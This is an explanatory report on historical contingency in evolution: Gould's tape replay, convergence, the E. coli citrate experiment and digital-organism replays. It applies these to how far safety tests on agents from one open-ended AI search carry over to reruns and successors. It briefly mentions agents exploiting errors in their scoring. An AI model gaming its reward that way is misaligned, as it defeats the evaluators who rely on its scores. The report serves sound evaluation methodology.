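# Historical contingency in open-ended search: whether a second run would produce the same agents

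## Gould's thought experiment, the reply from convergence, and the terms

Historical contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that need not have happened. Biologists have argued for decades over how much of it there is in the history of life, and the same question arises for open-ended search in artificial intelligence. An open-ended search keeps generating new problems or new solutions with no fixed final target. Some of these searches are evolutionary, meaning that a program copies candidate solutions, changes the copies at random and keeps the better ones. Others use gradients, meaning that training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, by small steps in the direction that improves the score. Both kinds can produce agents that their designers never specified.

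Suppose a developer runs such a search once and tests the resulting agents for dangerous behaviour. The results hold for those agents, but developers seldom stop at one search. They fix a bug, buy more computing power and start again, and they want to know how much of what they learned still holds. If almost any repetition would have produced agents that behave alike, one careful round of testing is informative about the next search's agents. If the behaviour depended on an accident early in the search, a clean result may have been luck, and any dangerous behaviour the tests found may never appear again.

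In this report, the recipe is everything the designers fix in advance: code, data, environment, objective and settings. A run is one complete execution of the recipe, and the seed is the number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A rerun is a new run of the same recipe from the beginning. A fork starts from a saved state of an earlier run, so the two share a history up to that point. A successor is a later and usually larger model, which developers train from scratch or build from its predecessor.

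### Replaying the tape of life

The debate in biology took its present form from *Wonderful Life* (Gould, 1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's book about the Burgess Shale, a fossil deposit in British Columbia some 530 million years old. The deposit preserves soft-bodied animals from shortly after the Cambrian explosion, when animals with hard parts first appear in the fossil record. Charles Walcott, who found it in 1909, sorted its animals into familiar groups. Harry Whittington and his colleagues later re-examined them and concluded that many belonged to no living group. Gould counted more than twenty basic designs of arthropod in the shale, of which four survived, and perhaps fifteen or more other anatomies distinct enough to have founded major branches of animal life. On this reading, the range of body plans was widest near the start and mostly narrowed afterwards.

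The survivors may have been better built, in which case the same ones would win every time, or the elimination may have worked more like a lottery. Gould proposed an experiment to decide between these explanations, though he thought nobody could perform it. It would rewind the tape of life to the Burgess seas, erase everything that happened afterwards, and let the tape run again. If luck picks ten survivors from a hundred designs, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets, so each replay would almost certainly produce a different one. Gould wrote of a million replays, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again."

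Gould's best evidence is that the surviving lines had no obvious advantage over those that died out. A palaeontologist in the Burgess seas would hardly have expected the rare *Sanctacaris* to outlast *Marrella*, the most common arthropod there, yet Gould says that *Sanctacaris*'s line lasted and *Marrella*'s did not. This is suggestive, but it shows only that palaeontologists cannot see an advantage in the fossils. An advantage in physiology or behaviour might not fossilise, and Gould granted that some groups may have had an edge that nobody knows how to identify. There is also only one outcome to study, and the figure of 17 trillion cannot support the idea of a lottery because it is calculated by assuming one.

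Gould argued that each step in evolution has causes and is not random, and that a historian can explain the whole path afterwards, although nobody could have predicted its end from its beginning. He also attributed a good deal to general laws. He suspected that the origin of life was virtually inevitable given the chemistry of the early oceans, and he expected mobile animals to be bilaterally symmetrical. For him, the dispute was about which outcomes general laws settle and which history settles, and he attributed almost everything people find interesting to history.

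### The reply from convergence

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, had studied the Burgess animals and had once written much as Gould did. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) quotes a 1985 paper in which Conway Morris imagined turning back the clock and getting wiwaxiids, a now-extinct group of Burgess animals, in place of molluscs. Conway Morris later became the leading advocate of the opposite view. His case rests on convergence, in which separate histories lead to similar outcomes.

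The camera eye is the standard example of convergence. *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*, a University of Cambridge article about one of Conway Morris's books, notes that octopuses and humans both have one, with a lens and a closely similar layout. Their last common ancestor lived about 550 million years ago and was possibly a slug-like creature without such an eye, so the camera eye evolved at least twice. Conway Morris (2010) gives many more examples in *Evolution*. Frogs in Madagascar and in Asia separately evolved burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms, and their tadpoles match too. Flight arose at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs and their bird descendants. *Life's Solution* (2024), the University of Edinburgh's notice of one of his lectures, adds a molecular example, the enzyme carbonic anhydrase, which evolved independently at least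 five times. He argues that only a tiny fraction of the astronomical number of conceivable organisms would work, and that natural selection drives lineages into that fraction by many routes.

The Caribbean anoles make a better test than any list of striking cases, because the number of trials is known. These small lizards live on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species occurs on more than one island, yet Beatty reports that each island has a short-legged lizard adapted to twigs, a long-legged lizard adapted to tree trunks and the ground, and two further types adapted to other parts of trees. According to the biologist Zachary Blount's account in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), Jonathan Losos and his colleagues ruled out in 1998 the possibility that each type evolved once and then spread. The twig lizard of one island is almost never a close relative of the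 twig lizards elsewhere, and its closest relatives are more commonly the other types on its own island, so evolution took much the same course separately on each island.

Lists of convergences usually leave out the cases where convergence could have happened but didn't, as Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review of the evidence. The anoles mostly avoid this problem. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved them. It is just as easy to list animals that evolved once and have no convergent counterpart, such as elephants, chameleons, the platypus and the octopus. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and kiwis, moas and a flightless parrot evolved there rather than equivalents of the missing mammals. Even the anoles only partly answer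 Gould, because they are all closely related. Close relatives share genes and ways of developing that predispose them to change alike, so evolution may be repeatable within a group but contingent between groups.

Foote (1998), in *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of Conway Morris's book *The Crucible of Creation*, observes that Gould and Conway Morris were partly arguing about different levels of description. A replay might well lack *Conus*, a genus of snails that stun their prey with toxins, and still have predators on the sea floor. Conway Morris did not deny that particular groups such as *Conus* are contingent, but he thought this trivial. Foote wanted to measure contingency instead, by dividing the total time during which conditions favoured some property by the time during which the property existed, and treating a high ratio as a sign of contingency. By this measure, large,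 fast filter-feeders such as whales are more contingent than Conway Morris had supposed, because conditions in the seas favoured them long before they appeared.

Anyone who reports on an artificial agent must also choose between describing broad properties and describing details. Ten runs of the same recipe might all produce agents that exploit errors in their scoring, which is a broad property, even if each agent exploits a different error. A detail, such as an agent collecting points by wedging itself into one corner of a map, may well be absent from the next run. Such details can still cause harm, even when the broad property recurs. When one of twelve laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate, Conway Morris accepted that the event was a genuine accident but judged it of "only parochial relevance", since most other micro-organisms can use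 citrate anyway. That is a fair answer about life in general, but a developer who releases a single line of agents has to deal with whatever accidents occurred in that line.

### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never defined "contingency", and he conflated two ideas that Beatty separates. In the unpredictability version, evolution can lead from the same starting point to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence version, the outcome depends on the starting point.

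P(O | s) is the probability that a process in state s ends in outcome O. The first kind of contingency holds when this probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the second when P(O | s) differs from P(O | s′) for two states s and s′. Beatty's example of a process with neither kind is a marble released inside a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts. A coin toss has only the first kind, while a ball set down on one side of a ridge has only the second, because the side determines whether it rolls left or right.

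Gould thought evolution was both unpredictable and causally dependent on the past. It is unpredictable because mutations occur at random and in no fixed order, and it depends on the past because organisms inherit traits from their ancestors. For example, neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged ancestors and still have the remains of a pelvis. Beatty combines the two ideas by defining an outcome as contingent when earlier states are necessary, or nearly necessary, for it but not sufficient.

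Gould sometimes described restarting from an identical point and sometimes from a slightly altered one, and scholars disagree about which replay he meant. Blount and colleagues think his words favour the altered start on the whole. Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* (2017), argues for the identical one. He says that an experimenter who begins by altering the past has assumed the difference whose origin was in question, whereas replays from the same point show whether chance alone would have produced it.

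The distinction matters in practice for computer programs. A program run with the same seed on deterministic hardware repeats itself exactly, so a rerun is informative only with a new seed. But a new seed commonly changes the initial weights as well as all later randomness, so such a rerun mixes Gould's two versions. A fork with fresh random choices is cleaner because it keeps the starting state identical and changes only later chance. A successor has a different starting point, so the second kind of contingency matters more, and agreement among a hundred reruns would not settle whether the finding survives the change in starting point.

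The philosopher Eric Cyr Desjardins (2009), in *Historicity in biology*, set out a general theory of processes whose outcomes can diverge and depend causally on the past, and he developed it partly through the notion of path dependence. As Blount and colleagues summarise it, a path-dependent system has several possible paths from its initial state and several possible outcomes, and the path taken changes the probability of each outcome. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, contrasts this with dependence on initial conditions alone. For example, a man's chance of dying from radiation after the Chernobyl disaster depends largely on the dose he received there. In a path-dependent process, the events along the way and their order also matter, so the same mutations in a different order may not produce the same trait.

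Desjardins's account joins Gould's two ideas. Chance events send identical populations down different paths, which leaves them in different states with different prospects. Sensitivity to history can therefore vary during a single process. An outcome may be undecided at one moment and, after some event, nearly certain or impossible.

### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Whether different paths lead to different ends depends on how the possible solutions relate to one another. Biologists picture these relations as an adaptive landscape, an idea the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the landscape is a genotype, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and a point's height is that genotype's fitness in a given environment. Selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and genetic drift (random changes in gene frequencies) scatter it.

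Two genes with two variants each are enough to show the difference that the terrain makes. The fitness values here are invented for illustration.

| Genotype | Fitness, smooth landscape | Fitness, rugged landscape |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Ab | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| aB | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| AB | 1.2 | 1.2 |

On the smooth landscape, every uphill path ends at AB. A population at ab may acquire A or B first, but once it has both, its genotype doesn't show which came first. On the rugged landscape, two identical populations that start at Ab under the same selection can end at different peaks, depending on which mutation spreads first. Both possible mutations are improvements. If B spreads first, the population reaches AB, the highest peak. If a spreads first, it reaches ab, where every further single mutation lowers fitness, and it stays there unless drift carries it across the valley or two mutations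 arrive together.

The landscape picture carries over to machine learning, with weights or program code in place of genes and the training score in place of fitness. It has limits in both fields. Real landscapes have so many dimensions that nobody can list the available paths. Blount and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning, because biologists usually infer that a landscape is rugged from the fact that populations diverged on it. Ruggedness then cannot independently explain the divergence. They add that organisms alter their own surroundings, which can move the peaks. This matters a great deal for open-ended search, because when the search keeps producing new tasks or opponents, the landscape changes as the agents climb it, and two runs that drift apart early may no longer be on the same landscape.

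### Three designs for replaying evolution

Biologists now routinely run small-scale versions of Gould's experiment, which he believed nobody could run. They mostly use microbes, which breed fast and can be frozen and revived. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies on 17 species and sorted them into three designs.

Thirty-five of the studies used the parallel replay experiment, in which identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions. Replicates tend to resemble each other most in overall fitness, less in their traits, and least in their genes. Sometimes they diverge more sharply. Collins and Bell kept five replicate populations of algae under raised carbon dioxide and saw two starkly different responses. Populations that match in the conditions where they evolved also often differ when experimenters move them elsewhere. The machine-learning counterpart is to train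 one recipe from scratch with several seeds and compare the finished agents. The differences between relocated populations suggest that agents with the same training scores may not be equivalent.

In an analytic replay experiment, researchers revive frozen samples of one population from several dates, let each evolve again many times, and record how often the outcome of interest returns. A jump in frequency between two dates shows roughly when the outcome became likely, and the researchers can then look for the event responsible. Blount and colleagues count only five studies that used some form of this design. In one, Meyer and colleagues replayed the evolution of a virus that had acquired a new way into its bacterial host, and found that the change depended on mutations in the host, which was evolving at the same time. The machine learning counterpart, which this report calls a replay experiment,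 starts many forks from each of several saved states of a run. Researchers proposed forking open-ended searches in 2020. A state's potentiation is the share of its forks that reach the outcome, which estimates P(O | s).

The historical difference experiment, used in fourteen studies, has two phases. Populations first acquire different histories, in the laboratory or in the wild, and then all evolve in one common environment while researchers watch whether the old differences fade. They often do. In a study of 230 yeast strains from a cross between two very different parents, later adaptation tended strongly to erase the effects of earlier history. In another study, two closely related genotypes of a virus kept distinctly different capacities for further improvement. Across these studies, selection made populations converge less the longer they had been apart and the more their earlier environments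 had differed. A developer can run the same kind of experiment by taking agents with different training histories, training them all on one new task, and checking which of their earlier habits persist. This design is the closest of the three to building a successor from its predecessor.

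## Twelve populations of E. coli and one that learned to eat citrate

The long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, is the parallel replay experiment that biologists have studied most closely. Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started it on 24 February 1988 by founding twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone and growing them side by side. The experiment is still running.

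Each population lives in its own flask, in a simple liquid medium with a small amount of glucose. Every day someone moves 1% of the cells into fresh medium. The cells multiply a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, use up the glucose and then stop growing until the next transfer. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the laboratory freezes what is left of each population (Fox and Lenski, 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). Researchers can later thaw a population's ancestors and compete them against their descendants, or let them evolve again.

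The populations' starting points and conditions are as close to identical as the laboratory can make them. Six populations differ from the other six by a genetic marker that has no effect on fitness and lets researchers tell competitors apart. The bacteria reproduce asexually and cannot pick up genes from one another, as Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, so new mutations supply all the variation. Any differences that develop between populations therefore come from which mutations arose, in what order, and which survived.

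The experiment moved to Michigan State University in 1991 and to the University of Texas at Austin in 2022. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that it has since returned to Michigan with its new director, Jeffrey Barrick. According to *Return of the coli* (2025), a post on the LTEE website, the laboratory restarted the count at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025 and had frozen the 82,500-generation samples by late November. At the usual pace, the populations would be close to 85,000 generations by December 2026.

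### What repeated and what did not

All twelve populations adapted to life in the flask in much the same way. Their fitness, measured by competing evolved cells against the ancestor, rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that in all twelve, the cells also grow faster on glucose, start growing sooner after each transfer and are larger than the ancestor's. Ten populations also came to coil their DNA more tightly. At least three genes had mutated in every population and several others in many of them, while most genes had not changed in any.

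The exact mutations almost always differ, even when they fall in the same gene. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, so the number of mutations varies greatly among populations. Blount and colleagues also report small, persistent differences in fitness, which suggest that the populations are climbing different fitness peaks. In many populations, two or more lineages came to coexist stably.

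The populations' performance varies far more on other sugars, such as maltose or lactose, than on glucose. Selection had kept growth on glucose similar across the populations, but it had never acted on the side effects that the same mutations would have on growth on other sugars.

For its first fifteen years, the LTEE looked like fairly good evidence for convergence. A biologist who had studied three or four of the populations could have predicted most of what mattered about the rest, as long as they all stayed on glucose. The prediction would have failed for one population, which underwent the largest change anyone has seen in the experiment.

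### The cloudy flask

The medium contains citrate at about twelve times the concentration of glucose. The citrate is there by historical accident. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the recipe to 1950, when microbiologists added citrate to make penicillin kill certain bacteria more effectively. A much smaller amount is enough to help *E. coli* take up iron, but laboratories kept copying the recipe. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long used this inability to help identify the species. It has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it normally switches the gene on only when oxygen is absent. Any cell that switched it on in the flask would gain a large food supply that the other cells could not use.

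On 25 January 2003 Tim Cooper, a member of the laboratory, found one flask much cloudier than the others. Every earlier flask like this had been contaminated, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. In April the flask turned cloudy again. This time the researchers tested the cells and found *E. coli* that carried the population's distinctive mutations and were growing on citrate. The restart was an accidental fork of the population, and it reached the same outcome because citrate users already made up about 1% of the frozen sample.

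Blount tested frozen samples to find when the citrate users had appeared. He found none at generation 31,000 and about 0.5% at 31,500. Their share rose to 15% and then 19% in the next two samples before collapsing to about 1.1% at generation 33,000, so the lineage that later took over the flask seems to have come close to dying out. The early citrate users were very poor at using citrate, and Blount's explanation for the collapse is that cells that couldn't use it at all acquired a mutation that made them better competitors for glucose.

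The genetic change was simple. A duplication of a stretch of DNA placed a copy of *citT* next to a promoter (a sequence that switches on the gene beside it) that works when oxygen is present. The *citT* transporter brings citrate in only by sending out succinate or a similar compound that the cell could have used. A later mutation activated another gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings succinate back in. Cells with both changes could use all the citrate in the flask, and the population grew several times larger.

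The non-users lived on glucose and on compounds that the citrate users released, and the two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out, according to *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015). Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, observe that no other population in the LTEE has produced citrate users in two more decades of daily transfers.

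### Replays from sixteen points in the past

Blount considered two explanations for why such a beneficial trait took so long to evolve and appeared only once. It might have required a single extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have required a fairly ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already had certain others, which would make the outcome historically contingent. By generation 30,000, each population had experienced billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters. Every typical one-step change had therefore occurred many times in each population, which rules out an ordinary mutation acting alone.

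Frozen samples from the population made it possible to test the explanations. If the trait needed only one rare mutation, clones from every date should evolve it again at the same low rate. If earlier mutations had made the trait easier to evolve, clones from later dates should evolve it more often. Blount and his colleagues took clones that could not use citrate from 16 points in the population's history, up to generation 32,500, and ran three sets of replays.

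In the flask replays, 72 populations evolved under the LTEE's own conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the two plate tests, cells were spread on dishes with citrate as the food and monitored for colonies. The smaller test used 340 dishes and lasted 59 days, while the larger used 2,800 dishes and about 40 trillion cells and lasted 45 days. The table shows how many of Blount's replays produced citrate users, grouped by the age of the clones.

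| Generation of the starting clone | Flask replays | Smaller plate test | Larger plate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |

All 17 successes came from clones of generation 20,000 or later. Blount found that the successful clones were later, on average, than they would be if all clones had the same chance, with significance that ranged from marginal to high across the three sets. This is good evidence for contingency, and it remains the best-known demonstration that an evolutionary outcome can depend on a population's particular past.

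The date of 20,000 is much less certain than the trend. Both successes from that generation came from a single clone, and without it the earliest success would come from generation 27,000. Chance could also explain the lack of successes before 20,000. If all 2,800 cultures in the larger plate test had been equally likely to succeed, all eight successes would still have fallen among the 2,000 from generation 20,000 onward about 7% of the time. Because the outcome is so rare, dating the event that made it likelier would take a great many forks. Researchers who work with digital organisms can run that many, and have measured potentiation generation by generation.

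Potentiation also did not make the outcome inevitable. Of the 36 flask populations that started from generation 30,000 or later, 32 failed to evolve citrate use in 3,700 generations, although the original population was by then within a few thousand generations of evolving it. Blount concludes that earlier mutations raised the rate of the change from immeasurably low to very low.

Blount then sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from the population. By generation 20,000 it had split into three lineages that coexisted. All three contained clones that could evolve citrate use, though not equally often, which suggests that at least two earlier mutations had helped.

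### An advantage that disappeared and came back

The replays showed roughly when the population became more likely to evolve citrate use, but not why. Leon and colleagues, who worked in Barrick's laboratory, investigated this without waiting for rare mutations. They inserted one working copy of the citrate transporter gene, already joined to its new promoter, into clones from different dates. They gave control clones the same insert without the gene. They then grew the two versions in competition under LTEE conditions to test whether the first step towards citrate use would have helped or harmed a cell from that date.

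They expected the step to become more useful as the population's history went on. What they found was stranger:

- In the ancestor and other early clones, the gene raised fitness by about 1.7%, with a margin of error that reached down to zero.
- Between about 10,000 and 20,000 generations, it lowered fitness by 5.4% in the lineage that later evolved the trait.
- By 25,000 to 27,000 generations, it made almost no difference.
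- From 29,000 generations, it raised fitness by 2.4%.

The gene did far more harm in some side branches. Five of the 23 additional clones the researchers tested lost more than 20% of their fitness, and in the two they examined further, the gene greatly delayed growth after each transfer.

Leon and colleagues think competition kept the first step from spreading at the beginning, even if it was slightly useful then. Early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1 or 2%, and cells with those mutations would soon have displaced any that could barely use citrate. The population then acquired mutations that made the first step harmful, so for thousands of generations selection would have removed any cell that took it. By generation 29,000, other mutations had undone the harm. The easy improvements on glucose had also run out, so an advantage of 2.4% was now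 among the largest available.

The researchers have candidates for the mutations responsible, mostly in genes that control how the cell processes carbon. The best evidence is for a mutation in *gltA*. When they removed it from the earliest known citrate user, the transporter became highly damaging. They also suspect that a mutation in *nadR* made the first step harmful, because it appeared at about the right time. All twelve populations have mutations in *nadR*. If the researchers are right, this convergent response to the same selection may have helped make the other eleven populations less likely to evolve citrate use.

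This account also changes what needs explaining. Blount had asked why the mutation was so hard to get. On Leon and colleagues' account, it could have occurred at almost any time, but its carriers had difficulty surviving until the second mutation, in *dctA*, made the trait advantageous.

### The same trait within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, object that the long wait was an artefact of the experiment's design. They grew *E. coli* either with citrate as its only food or with citrate and a little glucose or glycerol, which ran out overnight. In the second setup they transferred the cells weekly instead of daily, so cells that couldn't use citrate spent most of the time starving. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. The mutants they sequenced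 had changes affecting *citT* and *dctA*, the two genes involved in citrate use in the LTEE.

Comparing 12 generations with 31,000 slightly exaggerates the difference, because starving cells hardly divide. The difference in calendar time is still very large, weeks compared with fifteen years.

John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin supported the objection in a 2016 commentary, *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*. They suggested that citrate use begins with extra copies of the genes around *citT*. Cells lose these copies easily. Long starvation favours the cells that keep them, but in the LTEE, citrate use helps only during the short periods between the glucose running out and the next transfer. On this view, the delay came from intermittent selection and had little to do with history.

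Leon and colleagues, on Lenski's side, accept that direct selection is fast and explain the results by the difference in conditions. Cells in the LTEE spend only 16 to 18 hours a day without glucose, and a cell that grows more slowly after each transfer is at a disadvantage every day. Under direct selection, cells without the transporter cannot grow at all, so slower growth hardly matters and there are no glucose specialists to compete with. Leon and colleagues would therefore expect starvation to hide any effect of earlier mutations.

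The critics are right that the trait is not intrinsically rare, and their paper usefully corrects accounts that treat citrate use as a near-miracle. But their experiments do not show that history was irrelevant in the LTEE. The flask replays kept the LTEE's conditions and varied only the starting clone. None of the 36 populations founded from clones older than generation 30,000 evolved the trait, while four of the 36 founded from later clones did. Both groups underwent intermittent selection, so it cannot explain the difference by itself, although the difference rests on only four successes.

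The critics' data also show how much the details of the regime matter. They tested the LTEE's ancestral strain in twelve flasks with the LTEE's concentration of citrate, and six produced citrate users within nine weeks. Five of the six arose on glycerol and only one on glucose, the LTEE's food. A different laboratory strain evolved citrate use in 15 of 16 flasks. The ancestral strain has a defect that keeps *dctA* switched off, also an accident inherited from before 1988, and Van Hofwegen and colleagues offer it as one reason for the delay.

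All the successes on Blount's plates came from later clones. Cells on those plates had only citrate to grow on, so by Leon and colleagues' reasoning the age of the clone should have made little difference. Some earlier mutation may also have made the trait easier to produce, as Blount believes, or the early clones may have failed by chance.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim includes the environment and how long the process runs as well as the starting state s, because the probability P(O | s) depends on all three. Citrate use is close to inevitable for some strains of *E. coli* under prolonged starvation, but it has appeared in one population out of twelve in more than 80,000 generations of daily transfers with glucose. Each result applies only to its own conditions. Similarly, if a developer finds that an unwanted behaviour appeared in one training run out of twelve, that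 frequency applies only to the recipe used, and a recipe that rewards the behaviour more steadily could produce it every time.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Lenski's group had moved bacteria from its populations to a different food long before the citrate users appeared. Travisano, Mongold and colleagues published the experiment in 1995 as *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*. They took one clone from each of the twelve LTEE populations at generation 2,000 and used each clone to found three new populations. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations in the usual medium, with maltose in place of glucose.

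Three replicates of each clone are what make it possible to tell the causes apart. The final fitness of replicate k of clone j is a sum of four parts:

w(j,k) = m + A + H(j) + C(j,k)

Here m is the average fitness of the twelve clones on maltose at the start, and A is the change in the overall average by the end, which measures adaptation. H(j) is how much the descendants of clone j differ from the final overall average. Since all 36 populations had the same environment, a consistent difference between clones must come from their earlier history. C(j,k) is how much one replicate differs from the others of its clone. Those replicates had the same ancestor and environment, so only chance can make them differ.

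With only one replicate per clone, nobody could separate the effects of history and chance. A population that did badly might have inherited a bad starting point or missed the useful mutations. With three replicates per clone, the spread within each trio estimates the variance due to chance. Chance adds one third of that variance to the variance among the trios' averages, and the rest is the effect of history. The researchers also need to measure each population more than once, or measurement error would be counted as chance.

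The twelve clones began with very different fitness on maltose, although they had all adapted to glucose under identical conditions. Blount and colleagues report in their review that most of this difference had gone after 1,000 generations. The clones that started with the lowest fitness improved the most, so adaptation had largely erased the effect of history on fitness. Chance and history had a more lasting effect on cell size, which mattered less to fitness on maltose.

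Retraining agents with different pasts should produce a similar result. Their scores on the new task should converge, because training acts on the score directly. Training doesn't put the same pressure on habits that barely affect the score, so the agents may still differ in those. An evaluator who wants to know whether an old habit survived retraining has to test for the habit itself.

### Deeper histories

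The clones in the maltose experiment had been separated for only 2,000 generations, a short time for bacteria. In Blount and colleagues' survey of 51 experiments, populations that had been separated for longer converged less. For example, *E. coli* strains from different animal hosts adapted to a glucose medium at different rates, and their initial fitness in the laboratory did not explain the difference. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, so the survey supports this trend but does not estimate its size.

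Robert Woods and colleagues ran another of the surveyed LTEE replays. Two lineages had competed early in one of the populations, and the eventual winner was at first clearly less fit, so a prediction based only on fitness at that point would have been wrong. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from four early clones and found that those from the winning lineage were more likely to acquire large beneficial mutations, because of an interaction between mutations in two genes.

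Interactions of this kind, which geneticists call epistasis, can make an adaptive landscape rugged. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that without epistasis, later changes would not depend on earlier ones. Epistasis is also one reason why contingency should grow as histories diverge. Each new difference between two lineages can alter the value of many possible mutations, so the sets of mutations useful to each lineage become less alike.

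Xie, Pu and colleagues tested this over a much longer span in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* (2021). They studied the BCL-2 family, proteins that help control cell death in animals. From the sequences of living species, they inferred the family's ancestral proteins at several points in the distant past and made them in the laboratory. They then put ancient and modern versions through rapid artificial evolution, selecting for changes in binding partners that had also occurred in the family's real history. They repeated the process several times for each starting protein.

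As with maltose, differences between replicates of one starting protein measure chance, and consistent differences between starting proteins measure contingency. Chance mattered at every point because many different sets of mutations could produce the new binding. Contingency grew steadily with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, until it caused more of the differences in acquired mutations than chance did. Distantly related proteins acquired almost no mutations in common, even under identical strong selection for the same change in what they bound.

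## Digital organisms and programs replayed from saved states

Researchers can replay the evolution of computer programs thousands of times, although Gould thought that nobody could replay evolution. Each replay takes little more than a saved file and a new random seed.

A frozen vial holds a sample of a population, whereas a saved file can hold all of it, including each program's position and the contents of its memory. The software can also log every birth and mutation, so researchers can trace any program's ancestry back to the start of the run. If something surprising happened in an old run, they can repeat the run exactly by using the same seed, and record details they did not save the first time. Generations are also short, typically lasting a few seconds in Avida (O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues, 2014, *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*), a system that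 biologists and computer scientists have used for many such experiments.

### How Avida works

Avida is a virtual world of self-copying computer programs, which researchers call digital organisms. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) describe a typical set-up in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, where each organism's genome is a loop of simple instructions, with 26 possible instructions at each position. The ancestral organism had 100 instructions and could only copy itself.

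An organism runs its instructions in order, and some of these copy its genome into an offspring. In Bundy and colleagues' experiment, each copied instruction had a 0.7% chance of changing into another, and copying occasionally added or dropped an instruction. The offspring took a random place in a population of at most 3,600, killing any organism already there.

Digital organisms compete for processor time. Each can read in numbers and perform logical operations on them. The experimenters choose which operations to reward, and an organism that performs one runs its instructions faster, so it copies itself sooner. An organism's fitness is its rate of energy intake divided by the number of instructions it must run to produce one offspring. No single instruction performs a rewarded operation, so the organisms have to evolve combinations of instructions that do.

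Natural selection in Avida is real in the sense that organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, without anyone scoring them and picking parents. Avida is still a poor model of any particular species, because its populations and genomes are far smaller than even those of bacteria, and experimenters usually set much higher mutation rates to compensate. Bundy and colleagues use it to test general ideas about evolution, such as whether a long history can outweigh selection.

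### Nineteen runs that differed only in their seeds

*Replaying the Tape*, published in 1998 by Tim Taylor and John Hallam at the University of Edinburgh, reported an early parallel replay experiment in software. They knew of no earlier published systematic study of contingency in systems of self-copying programs. They ran their own system, Cosmos, which resembles Avida, 19 times, changing only the random seed. Every run began with the same 64 ancestral programs and lasted 300,000 time steps.

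Of the twelve measures tracked, five, including population size and the age at which programs died, showed no general trend and were very similar across runs. The other seven changed during the runs and sometimes ended up far apart from one run to another. These were program length, the time a program took to copy itself, the number of different programs in the population, and four measures of how long and how widely each type of program had persisted.

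To test these differences, Taylor and Hallam took ten evenly spaced values of each measure from each run and compared every pair of runs. On six of the seven measures, the average run differed significantly from between 8 and 13 of the other 18. Many of these differences were not significant under a stricter test, and Taylor and Hallam estimated that each run differed from between a third and a half of the others. When they instead compared how much each measure had changed from one sample to the next, almost all the differences disappeared. They concluded that the runs behaved alike over any short stretch, but that small differences had accumulated into significantly different outcomes.

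The conclusion is reasonable, but the test overstates the evidence for it. If one run gains an early lead and keeps it, all ten comparisons favour that run. The test counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence, even though they all come from one event.

Taylor and Hallam also used their results to recommend nine runs in total. If a rerun has at most a two-thirds chance of resembling the original, the chance that n reruns all resemble it is at most (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at eight reruns. Nine runs are enough only for differences as common as those in Cosmos. If a trait appears in one run out of twelve, as citrate use did in the LTEE, there is about a 46% chance that none of nine runs will show it.

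Runs can also produce qualitatively different organisms. White and Adami, in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, studied 501 replicate populations of digital organisms in an environment with at least two ways to succeed. Organisms could copy themselves quickly, or they could grow complex enough to exploit the environment's resources, but then they lived longer and copied more slowly. An average over both kinds of run would not accurately describe either kind.

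### How a longer past changes later evolution

The researchers who ran the maltose experiment suspected that a history much longer than its 2,000 generations on glucose might leave differences that even intense selection could not remove. They could not easily test this with bacteria, but Avida is well suited to testing it.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami moved adapted populations of digital organisms into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. This effect was larger when the old and new environments were similar than when they were very different.

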